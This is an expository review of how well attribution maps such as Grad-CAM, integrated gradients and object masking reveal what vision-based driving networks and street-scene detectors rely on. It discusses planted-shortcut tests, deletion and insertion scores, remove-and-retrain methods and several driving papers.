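Researchers can test whether maps reveal a shortcut by planting one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

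They then checked that the network used the signal by adding it to images the network had placed in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. This check measures reliance directly, so the researchers knew what a correct map should show.

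They tested four kinds of map, not including Grad-CAM, and compared them using structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The ideal map for a network with the shortcut highlights only the tag. For the tag in the hand X-rays, the similarities were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network, tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
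| Normal network, tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network against normal network, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the maps highlight a visible tag when the network uses it. In the second row, they also resemble the ideal map, though somewhat less, when the network doesn't use the tag. For dog breeds, the gradient map of the normal network matched the ideal map slightly better than that of the shortcut network did (0.76 against 0.71). Part of this similarity may come from the large dark area that the maps share, but false alarms are still a serious concern.

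The third row represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this situation. On their scale, values below 0.4 mean the maps of the two networks look quite different. But the engineer wouldn't have a normal network for comparison, and a difference in maps of untagged images wouldn't indicate that a tag was involved.

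All four methods did poorly at showing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A blur isn't an object an engineer can recognise in a map. The distorted poles that some versions of PilotNet learned to steer by were probably more like the blur than the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a classifier with a shortcut a median score of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. People who received no explanation or warning gave it a median of 4. The maps may therefore have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only the group that received the warning and used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class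 depends on a concept the user chooses.

Explanations have exposed shortcuts in some cases. Adebayo and colleagues cite Ribeiro and colleagues, whose LIME method revealed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The textbook experiment with an added marker may be another case, since Grad-CAM's hottest point usually fell on the marker's location. But in many such cases, the researchers already knew or suspected what the shortcut was. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of finding unknown shortcuts and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect them.

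In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test for driving. They planted the previous-action symbol in 15 Atari games, and the average score of ordinary imitation-trained networks fell in every game. They also trained driving networks in CARLA but planted no symbol there. The paper's example maps come from two moments of CARLA driving and display the strength of the last layer's activations, so they can't show whether a map would have revealed a planted shortcut.

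The missing test of whether Grad-CAM reveals a shortcut would be fairly simple. An engineer could draw the previous steering command as a symbol in one corner of the CARLA image, train a network on those images, and confirm that the network relies on the symbol by changing it and seeing whether the steering changes. Grad-CAM should then highlight that corner. To check for false alarms, the engineer could train a second network with random symbols, for which Grad-CAM should leave the corner dark.

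## Judging and training driving networks by how their maps look

Papers that propose a new driving network often print its attribution maps next to those of an older network and present the difference as an improvement. *Multimodal RGB-D Autonomous Agents* (Clement, 2025) lists attention maps with mean squared error as measures of a network's performance. These comparisons tend to conflate the claims that the map looks sensible, that the network drives better, and that the network relies on what the map highlights. A person can judge whether a map looks sensible, and driving tests show whether a network drives better. Testing whether the network relies on the highlighted regions requires changing or removing them and measuring the effect.

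### Four networks and a red light

*Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained in CARLA to output steering, throttle and brake from one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. The network also labels each pixel by category, estimates distances, and classifies the traffic light ahead as red, yellow, green or absent. Separate attention modules adjust the shared image features for each task.

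Ishihara and colleagues compared it with three other networks trained on the same data: a version without the attention modules, the speed-predicting network of Codevilla and colleagues, and an earlier multi-task network that learned perception and driving in separate stages. In the table, success means reaching the goal in a town not in the training data without a serious collision. The last two columns give the percentage of red lights the car ran.

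| Network | Success, empty streets | Success, regular traffic | Success, dense traffic | Red lights run, straight routes, new town | Red lights run, dense traffic, training town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier multi-task network | 66% | 50% | 20% | 15.9% | 9.3% |
| Codevilla and colleagues' network | 57% | 44% | 17% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| New network without attention | 76% | 62% | 23% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
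| New network with attention | 90% | 69% | 37% | 5.4% | 10.7% |

The attention modules clearly helped the network complete routes in the new town, although the advantage in dense traffic disappeared when the weather was also new. Running a red light did not count as a failure, so success does not show that the network obeyed traffic lights. The red-light results are mixed. The 10.7% in dense traffic has a standard deviation of 19.1 over three training runs, so its difference from 3.0% may well be due to chance.

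Ishihara and colleagues picked the images for their maps at random, which is better practice than printing the clearest ones. They computed a Grad-CAM map for each of the three controls and added the maps together. They report that the maps of all four networks could cover meaningful regions, such as the centre line or the edge of the sidewalk. The maps for the network of Codevilla and colleagues also highlighted some irrelevant points, and those for the earlier multi-task network highlighted large areas. The new network's maps highlighted only narrow regions, such as the centre of the road or the vehicle ahead.

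These maps can't explain why the new network drove better. The images came from the training town in familiar weather, where all four networks completed at least 94% of routes in empty streets. The gap of 33 percentage points between the best and the worst appeared in the new town, so maps from there would have been more relevant. A narrow map also isn't obviously a good sign, since a network that used the whole width of the road should have a broad one. When the three maps are added together, a car that affects only the brake looks the same as one that affects only the steering.

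The maps for the traffic-light classifier are harder to interpret. When the light was red, the maps for the two multi-task networks without attention highlighted the whole light, including the pole. The map for the network with attention was more tightly focused on the light but left out the red lamp, the only part that shows the light is red.

The lamp is probably missing because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. It would have only 12 × 5 cells for these images if the maps came from the last convolutional layer. But a centre line is just as thin, so an engineer who accepts this explanation can't treat heat on the line as evidence that the network uses it.

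Even a map centred on the lamp would explain only the classification. The classifier and the controls have separate attention modules, and the paper doesn't list the classifier's answer among the driving module's inputs. The network could therefore recognise a red light and still drive through it. Recolouring the lamp green and recording the change in brake output would test whether the car responds to the lamp, but the paper reports no such test.

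### Training attention towards chosen objects

In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) started from the problem that the maps of CIL++, an imitation-trained network with three cameras, were far from readable even when the network drove perfectly. They report this from experience and not as a measured result, but they do show a scene in which the network correctly brakes for a pedestrian while its map makes little sense. An unreadable map is therefore weak evidence that a network drives badly.

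The CIL++ maps show attention weights, not Grad-CAM. CIL++ contains a transformer, which computes how strongly each location in the camera images should draw on every other location. Averaging these weights gives one number per location, and the numbers add up to 1.

Porres and colleagues trained the network to put this attention where they thought a driver's should be. CARLA supplies the category and distance of every pixel, so they could automatically make masks of nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. "Nearby" meant within 20 metres in towns with single-lane roads and 40 metres in the others. They shrank each mask to the size of the attention grid, scaled it to add up to 1, and added a penalty to the training loss. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the loss is

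$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + 10\sum_j M_j \log\frac{M_j}{A_j},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ is the error in steering and acceleration, $M_j$ is the mask's share at location $j$, and $A_j$ is the attention there.

Suppose there are four locations, and the mask gives half its weight to a pedestrian and half to a lane marking. If the network spreads its attention equally, the sum is log 2, or about 0.69. If it puts 0.45 on each of the two objects and 0.05 on each of the other two locations, the sum falls to 0.11. Multiplying by 10 gives penalties of 6.9 and 1.1. The driving error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ can't exceed 2 if both outputs stay between −1 and 1, so the penalty for misplaced attention can be larger than the penalty for any driving mistake.

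Porres and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to use the masks. One gives the mask to the network as an extra image channel, and the other multiplies the image by the mask, which blacks out everything else. Both need a second network to predict the masks while the car is driving. The results below are for networks trained on 14 hours of driving in one town and tested in another, in new weather. The driving score combines the distance completed with a deduction for infractions.

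| Use of the masks | Routes completed | Driving score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 60.5 |
| Extra image channel | 42.0% | 59.3 |
| Image multiplied by the mask | 66.0% | 77.3 |
| Attention trained towards the mask | 79.3% | 85.7 |

Attention training still gave 71.3% when the researchers added noise to the masks. It helped most when data was scarce, raising success from 16% to 65% with four hours of recordings. With 55 hours from several towns, success hardly changed (70.0% to 73.3%), but the driving score rose from 36.5 to 58.2, mostly because the car committed fewer infractions.

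This is strong evidence that attention training improved driving in the simulator. The maps also became much easier to read, with heat on the chosen objects, but the penalty trained the network to produce such maps, so they would look this way whether or not the objects determined the steering.

The network may still rely on other things for two reasons. First, Porres and colleagues applied the penalty to the last of four attention layers, after the earlier layers have mixed information between locations. The network also adds the car's speed to the image features before the first layer, so attention on a pedestrian's location may partly pass on the speed. Second, a standard transformer has skip connections that carry each location's features past the attention step, and CIL++ averages over all locations at the end, so a location with almost no attention can still affect the steering.

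The improvement in driving isn't conclusive evidence either. To direct attention to pedestrians, the network has to learn to detect them, and better detection could improve driving by itself. Ishihara and colleagues trained a version of their network without attention to label objects, and it completed 76% of routes in the empty new town. The network of Codevilla and colleagues, which didn't learn to label objects, completed 57%. Testing a CIL++ network trained to label the same objects, with no attention penalty, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

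Multiplying the image by the mask gives better evidence about reliance. The driving network receives only black pixels wherever the mask is zero, so it can't use trees or buildings there. It still completed 66% of routes, compared with 41% for the ordinary network, which had the same recordings but received the full image. The chosen objects were evidently enough for the network to drive better. But this result comes from a separately trained network, and it doesn't show which of the chosen objects mattered.

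### Maps that leave out the later layers

Neural circuit policies are very small control networks inspired by nervous systems. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained one for lane keeping. Convolutional layers reduce the camera image to 32 features, and a circuit of 19 neurons with 253 connections turns these into steering commands. They report that the network generalised better than far larger networks and was more robust. One of the larger networks, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), did best on recorded drives but failed to drive properly under disturbances.

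The case for these circuits rested partly on which areas of the image their maps highlighted. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that the networks focus on the kerbside and the horizon, and called this "highly desirable" and unique among AI systems. This focus may not be unique, since PilotNet's maps also highlighted lane lines and, on unmarked roads, the grass at the roadside.

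The larger problem is that the maps came from VisualBackProp, so they leave out everything after the convolutional layers, as PilotNet's maps do. Here that means all 19 neurons of the circuit. The circuit's small size makes each neuron's activity easier to follow, but that advantage doesn't depend on the map.

Later publicity made stronger claims. OpenGov Asia reported that the networks focused on the horizon and the road's borders as a human would, and Hasani described the systems in MIT News (2021) as reasoning causally. A map that resembles human attention can't support a causal claim. Editing the horizon out of the image and measuring how the steering changes would be a more direct test.

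Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also used maps that leave out the later layers, but they scored them with numbers. They started from TCP, a network that plans from a single front camera, and added a training loss that is lower when feature maps are active in different places. For each feature map, the software turns the activations into shares that add up to 1 and scales them by how active the map is overall. It then takes the largest scaled share across the maps at each position and adds these up, and a higher total lowers the loss. Two equally active maps give a total of 1 if all their activation is at the same position and 2 if it is at different positions.

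On CARLA test routes, the driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9. The car ran fewer red lights (0.01 per kilometre, down from 0.04) but more stop signs (0.14, up from 0.09). Mirzaie and Rosenhahn say the original network ran fewer stop signs because it drove more slowly and so more often happened to meet the simulator's definition of stopping.

The improvement depended heavily on the weight given to the new loss. Six weights gave driving scores from 42.9 to 60.4, and four of those scores were below the original network's 53.1, so rewarding varied feature maps evidently doesn't improve driving reliably. The researchers chose the best weight on the same routes, which makes the rise from 58.6 to 70.7 on CARLA's public leaderboard more convincing, because the leaderboard uses secret routes.

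Mirzaie and Rosenhahn made their maps with EigenCAM, which shows the main pattern of activation in a layer without using gradients or the network's output. They compared the highlighted area with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the highlighted share of the boxes' area rose from 9% to 30%, and the results in the other three towns were similar. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn interpret this as a stronger focus on the objects that matter for decisions.

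But the share of the highlighted area that lay inside a box stayed at 2%. If $G$ is the area of the boxes, $S$ the highlighted area and $I$ their overlap, then

$$\frac{S}{G}=\frac{I/G}{I/S},$$

which rises from 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 to 0.30/0.02 = 15. The inputs are rounded averages, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the highlighted area more than tripled. The new maps cover more of the pedestrians and vehicles largely because they cover more of everything. A map that highlighted the entire image would score 100% on the same measure.

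Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the total heat in each map with the steering. For one of the network's two steering outputs, the correlation was 0.122 with the new loss and −0.223 without it. They count the positive sign in the new network's favour and report about three times as much explained variance, but their table gives a ratio of 0.30. The squared correlations match the table, with heat explaining 1.5% of the variation in steering in the new network and 5.0% in the old one. For the other output, heat explains more of the variation in the new network, 3.5% against 0.4%. The sign means little in either case, since it shows only whether there is more heat when the car steers one way than the other.

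### Grad-CAM figures in recent planner papers

A Grad-CAM map is relevant to driving only if it explains the planned path or the controls, but recent papers often apply Grad-CAM to other outputs.

Song and Hwang (2026), in *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets*, developed a way to pretrain the part of a planner that builds its bird's-eye-view features. During pretraining, this part learns to predict from camera images whether a laser scanner would find obstacles, or no data, along various paths the car might take. The engineers then discard the small prediction head and train the whole planner as usual. On nuScenes, the effect on planning was as follows:

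| Planner | Average error, without and with pretraining | Collision rate, without and with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-Tiny | 0.66 m, 0.60 m | 0.51%, 0.19% |
| GenAD | 0.59 m, 0.54 m | 0.37%, 0.21% |
| VAD-Base | 0.74 m, 0.56 m | 0.31%, 0.40% |

All three planners came closer to the human driver's path, but VAD-Base's planned paths also had more collisions. In closed loop, pretraining raised the driving score of a fourth planner, UniAD-Tiny, from 48.5 to 58.8, although its infractions were more frequent or more severe. That test covered nine routes, each driven once.

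Song and Hwang report, under the heading of explainability, that Grad-CAM highlights vehicles and pedestrians after pretraining. The figure they cite shows maps for the bird's-eye-view features, not for the plan. A pedestrian can change those features a lot without moving the planned path if the planning layers don't use the change. The supplement includes Grad-CAM maps for the planning output, but they are for VAD-Base, the planner whose collision rate rose. Song and Hwang don't mask any highlighted object to see whether the path changes.

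Song and Hwang are more careful about another test, in which they trained simple classifiers to read obstacles from the bird's-eye-view features. They note that the classifiers' success doesn't show that the planner uses this information, and the same caution applies to their Grad-CAM figure. They also tested reliance directly by scrambling the positions of the features or swapping in features from another scene, which made the predictions worse. But they ran this test on the small prediction head, which is no longer there when the planner drives.

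The gap between what a map shows and what the network relies on is widest in *PRIMEDrive-CoT* (Mandalika, V and Nambiar, 2025). The system detects objects with a laser scanner, estimates the risk each one poses, and produces a driving decision with a written explanation. The paper overlays Grad-CAM maps on images from the car's cameras, and the heat falls on vehicles ahead, pedestrians and obstacles at intersections. According to the paper, these maps "validate the reasoning behind decisions".

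Mandalika and colleagues also removed the camera images altogether. Detection accuracy stayed at 89.39%, and the other four detection measures didn't change. They conclude that the system uses the camera images for verification, not prediction.

If that is right, the gradient of a decision with respect to the camera features is zero, and a Grad-CAM map of the decision should be blank. The printed maps must therefore be for some other output, which the paper doesn't identify. An operator who saw a pedestrian highlighted in the camera image would learn little about whether the laser scanner had detected that pedestrian.

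## Scoring Grad-CAM by masking on three driving classifiers

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) at Nagoya University compared Grad-CAM with three other methods on three driving networks. They judged the attribution maps by their appeal to people and by what happened when the highlighted regions were masked. Among the three methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM ranked second on one network, last on another and first on the third.

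### The networks and the maps

Each network receives two consecutive frames and outputs three yes-or-no answers rather than a steering angle: whether the car can accelerate, steer left and steer right. The training data is 500 two-frame clips labelled the same way. In one clip, acceleration is the only available action because there are solid yellow lines on the left and vehicles on the right. Zhang and colleagues prefer such labels to recorded driving because a driver picks one of several acceptable actions, and labels taken from the recording would mark the others as wrong.

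Two of the networks, LRCN-18 and LRCN-50, process each frame with a ResNet of 18 or 50 layers and combine the frames in an LSTM. The third, a 3D-CNN, uses convolutions over both time and the image. Judging by their layer sizes, the first two appear to have kept ResNet's global average pooling. If so, Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm there, and any weakness in its maps has another cause, such as the coarse grid.

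The comparison includes Grad-CAM, the input gradient, integrated gradients and object masking. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2023) introduced object masking in *More Persuasive Explanation Method for End-to-End Driving Models*. It covers the box around one vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light at a time and ranks the objects by how much covering each one changes the prediction.

Integrated gradients fades the image in from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way:

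$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

This helps where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 10 as a lane marking's brightness goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 10. At a brightness of 4 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map shows the marking as dark. Along the path from 0 to 4, the gradient is 10 for the first quarter and zero for the rest, so it averages 2.5. Multiplying that average by the brightness of 4 gives 10, the full effect of removing the marking.

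The result depends on the baseline, as Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Smaller is Better*, a study of traffic-sign classifiers. With a black baseline, any pixel that is already black scores zero. The map could therefore fail to highlight the shadow under a car ahead even if the network relied on it.

### Deletion and insertion

To score a map, the software masks the highest-ranked 1% of the image, runs the network again and compares its answers with the original ones. It then masks larger and larger shares, up to 60%, the most that the object boxes covered in any clip. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

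$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[F_1\big(f(m_a(x)),\,f(x)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{AUC}=\int g(a)\,da,$$

where $m_a(x)$ is the image with the top $a$ percent masked and $f$ gives the network's answers. A lower area is better, because it means that the answers changed sooner.

$F_1$ measures the agreement between the two sets of answers. Suppose a network answers "yes" to steering left in 100 clips. After masking, it keeps 60 of those answers and adds 20 new ones. Then $F_1$ is $2\cdot60/(2\cdot60+20+40)$, or 0.67. Zhang and colleagues average $F_1$ over the three actions. If masking never changed an answer, the area from 1% to 60% would be 59, so a score of 41 means an average $F_1$ of about 0.7.

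This measure counts a change in confidence only if it flips an answer. If the cut-off is 50%, a region counts as having no effect even when removing it lowers the network's confidence in steering left from 95% to 55%. The paper also doesn't state which of the three answers each map explains. A good map for steering left could score badly because two thirds of the score concerns the other actions.

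Researchers often pair deletion with insertion, which starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a higher area under the curve is better. The two scores can disagree when inputs are redundant. For example, if two lane markings are redundant, inserting one restores the prediction even though deleting one changes nothing. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) reports both scores for planners.

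### Grad-CAM's place depends on the network

The deletion scores were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Input gradient | Object masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 41.10 | 32.01 | 44.27 | 30.94 |
| LRCN-50 | 47.30 | 42.18 | 46.37 | 40.01 |
| 3D-CNN | 38.64 | 38.97 | 39.37 | 33.41 |

Grad-CAM's first place on the 3D-CNN means little, since the three pixel methods are within 0.73 points of one another, or about 0.01 in average $F_1$. It trails integrated gradients by much more on the other two networks, 9.1 and 5.1 points. An engineer can't assume from Grad-CAM's results on one driving network that it will be the best or worst choice for a new one.

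The scores also can't be compared between networks. All four methods scored worst on LRCN-50, probably because its answers change less under any mask. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) found a related problem with a pedestrian detector. One method's deletion score correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the detector's confidence before masking. Low-confidence detections seemed better explained mainly because their confidence had less room to fall. Even among detections with similar confidence, the scores differed between two driving datasets.

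This matters for studies that use Grad-CAM to compare networks. In *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, Chalom (2024) combined Grad-CAM with labels for the parts of the scene on six steering networks, and concluded that three had learned meaningful information and three had not. The dissertation's abstract cites the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues as validation for Grad-CAM. Those tests can't show that Grad-CAM is equally faithful on all six networks, so some of the differences Chalom found may come from Grad-CAM rather than the networks.

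### What the drivers preferred

Five people with driving licences rated the maps from 1 to 5, and at least three of them judged each clip.

| Map | LRCN-18 | LRCN-50 | 3D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object masking | 4.20 | 3.52 | 3.82 |
| Input gradient | 3.43 | 2.99 | 3.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.31 | 2.74 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.20 |

The participants also did an insertion test, in which they saw partly hidden images that revealed the highest-ranked regions first and judged which actions were available. Their answers matched those they gave for complete images about equally well with every method, with $F_1$ between 71.9% and 75.7%. Object masking scored slightly higher than the other methods on all three networks.

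Zhang and colleagues use these tests to measure how persuasive a map is, meaning how well people understand it and agree with it, whereas a faithful map has to reflect what the network relies on. Of the three pixel methods, drivers rated the input gradient highest on every network, but its deletion score was the worst on two networks and the second worst on the other. On LRCN-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of the three and the lowest rating. These results suggest that ratings are a poor way to find a faithful map, but they don't show that drivers prefer unfaithful ones, because the differences in rating are small and come from only five people.

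A low rating can also reflect a real problem with the network. If a network uses the sky to decide whether the left lane is free, a faithful map will highlight the sky and a driver will probably give it a 1. An engineer who then switches to a method with better ratings may miss the problem.

Other work on street scenes still uses criteria that don't test faithfulness. In *CROCODILE* (2024), Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues trained networks on the same 500 clips and judged their maps by driver ratings and by the share of heat that fell on objects. A program that coloured in every vehicle without running the network would score 100% on the second measure. In *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision* (2024), Mastroianni and Sager-Müller named Grad-CAM their first choice for networks that label the pixels of street images. They considered its speed, its stability under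 changes in brightness, the location and concentration of its heat, and its readability, but didn't test whether removing the highlighted pixels changed the labels.

### Grading a masking method by masking

Object masking had the best deletion score on all three networks, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is more faithful than the pixel methods. But it ranks objects by masking them and recording the change in the prediction, and the deletion test scores the ranking the same way. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their method "happens to align well" with the evaluation. Similarly, in Florez-Zela's results, D-RISE, which builds its map by masking random parts of the image, had a better deletion score (0.112) than EigenCAM (0.350), which involves no masking.

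The result is still useful. If reliance means the effect of masking, measuring that effect directly should work better than estimating it from gradients, and on these networks it did. But the advantage over integrated gradients on LRCN-18 was only 1.07 points. A harder test would rank the objects by masking them and grade the ranking with counterfactual edits.

The object and pixel scores also come from different mixes of clips. Pixels can be masked to cover any share of an image, but objects are masked as whole boxes. At each share, the object curve therefore uses only clips in which some number of top-ranked boxes covers that much of the image, and a fitted curve fills the gaps. At 50%, those clips have many objects or very large ones, while the pixel curves still include clips of open roads. The networks may change their predictions more easily in crowded scenes.

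Like NVIDIA's pixel-shift experiment, the comparison lacks a random control, so we can't tell how much better than chance 41.10 is. Some recent studies of other classifiers include one. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM's insertion score was 0.888, compared with 0.605 for a random ordering. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, also reports that attribution maps beat a random control on insertion, which it describes as more informative than deletion when a leaf dominates the image.

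For the driving networks, the random masks should also have the same shapes as the real ones. Grad-CAM's masks could be compared with random patches, the input gradient's with scattered pixels, and the object method's with the same boxes in shuffled order.

### Masked images as unfamiliar inputs

A masked street image looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the mask as well as to the missing region. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the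 first classifier failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

Scattered masks could therefore have made integrated gradients look better than Grad-CAM on the driving networks. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the input gradient usually gives scattered masks too and scored worse than Grad-CAM on LRCN-18.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR uses the attribution method being tested to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked fraction with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the method found the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. By this test, the input gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ordering.

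That experiment didn't include Grad-CAM, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs and found Grad-CAM among the best methods. With integrated gradients, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed. This ranking reverses the one on LRCN-18 and LRCN-50. The images and networks were different, but the choice of test may well explain part of the reversal.

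Retraining has its own weakness because the score comes from a different network. Suppose, as in de Haan and colleagues' example, a network brakes whenever a dashboard light comes on, and a map correctly highlights the light. ROAR would mask the light and train a new network, which could learn to predict the recorded braking just as well from pedestrians. Accuracy then wouldn't fall, so the correct map would fail the test.

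The mask itself can also reveal the correct answer. If a map highlights a car blocking the left lane, masking the car leaves a grey patch on the left, and the new network can learn that such a patch means "can't steer left". In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes using only their masks. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

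Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (correlation −0.01). The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders.

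ROAR and ROAD both still give smooth maps better scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps, which can't add any information about the network. The blurred maps still scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD. The shape of the mask has a large effect even when it has nothing to do with the network. A retrained classifier was right 71% of the time when half of each bird photograph was removed as scattered random pixels, but only 28% of the time when half was removed as one random rectangle. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth from the start, so its good ROAR results may partly reflect their shape.

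*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak by masking the training and test images in the same way, with masks that don't depend on the attribution method or the label. An engineer could train a driving network on images with random patches missing, but the scores would apply only to the network trained that way. *What Do They See?* (2026) instead edits objects in the camera images, because masks can introduce new evidence.

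### A newer benchmark on street scenes

In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) tested Grad-CAM on two object detectors using Cityscapes, a set of street images. The scores below use the detector's confidence in the object's class. ODAM, a method inspired by Grad-CAM, explains one detected object at a time. EIVE, the paper's own method, uses the detector's attention.

| Map | DETR, deletion | DETR, insertion | Deformable DETR, deletion | Deformable DETR, insertion |
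|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| ODAM | 0.876 | 0.007 | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| D-RISE | 0.898 | 0.003 | 0.142 | 0.171 |
| EIVE | 0.838 | 0.011 | 0.156 | 0.235 |

Grad-CAM ranks last in every column. Its hottest point fell on the object it was supposed to explain in only 4.9% of cases for DETR and 1.9% for Deformable DETR. The DETR insertion scores are close to zero for every method, so they are weak evidence of which is best, but Grad-CAM's deficit on Deformable DETR is large.

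The benchmark is hard for Grad-CAM because a street scene contains many small objects and each map has to single out one. A planned path can depend on several vehicles and the road layout, so Grad-CAM might do better on a planner. Xiang and colleagues don't report a random ordering either, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM's maps were any better than chance on these detectors.

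## Gradients and ablation compared on one planner with many inputs

Masking parts of a camera image can't show how much the image matters compared with the planner's other inputs, such as the route and speed. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu compared ten inputs of DriveInsight, a planner that drives in the CARLA simulator. They removed each input, examined when the gradients rose, and edited inputs to see how the car reacted. They concluded from the removals that the map, the route command and the lists of obstacles and stop signs are insignificant, but from the gradients that the planner is sensitive to each of them in particular situations.

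### The inputs and a Grad-CAM map for waypoints

DriveInsight combines images from four cameras, laser-scanner measurements and its memory of earlier frames into bird's-eye-view features. It also receives nine inputs as structured data. Two are the car's current and previous speed. Four are a map and the positions or states of obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs, which come straight from the simulator and so contain no detection errors. The last three are the route command, a target point that can be hundreds of metres away, and the routing, a chain of points one metre apart along the lane. The planner learned to output waypoints by training on 1.8 million frames of a rule-based expert's driving. During training, the researchers hid some inputs at random to discourage shortcuts.

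For the attribution maps, they adapted Grad-CAM to the two coordinates of a waypoint, $x$ (forwards) and $y$ (sideways). Each feature map $A^k$ gets a separate weight for each coordinate:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad c\in\{x,y\},$$

where $p^c$ is the predicted coordinate and $Z$ is the number of cells. The heat is the root of the summed squares:

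$$F=\sqrt{\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^xA^k\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^yA^k\Big)^2}.$$

If the weighted sums at one cell are 3 for $x$ and −4 for $y$, the heat there is 5. This version has no ReLU, so it keeps negative contributions, but like an absolute value it drops their signs.

The method still averages over cells, so sideways effects can cancel, for example when one feature map responds to parked cars on both sides of the road.

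The researchers computed these maps for the bird's-eye-view features and for the front camera's features. The bird's-eye-view maps highlighted obstacles ahead, stop lines and traffic at junctions, while the front-camera maps highlighted traffic lights, lanes and vehicles. On empty roads, the highlighted areas shifted to lane markings, lights and signs.

They also masked random parts of the bird's-eye-view features, and the car then collided, ran red lights and left the road more often. The paper doesn't report masking the cells with the highest attribution, which would have tested the maps.

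### Driving scores beside gradients

In the ablation experiment, the researchers set one input at a time to zero and let the planner drive. The experiment almost certainly used the 32 routes of 70 metres each in the Town05 Short benchmark, because its baseline matches DriveInsight's result on that benchmark. The driving score is the percentage of a route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with collisions and traffic violations.

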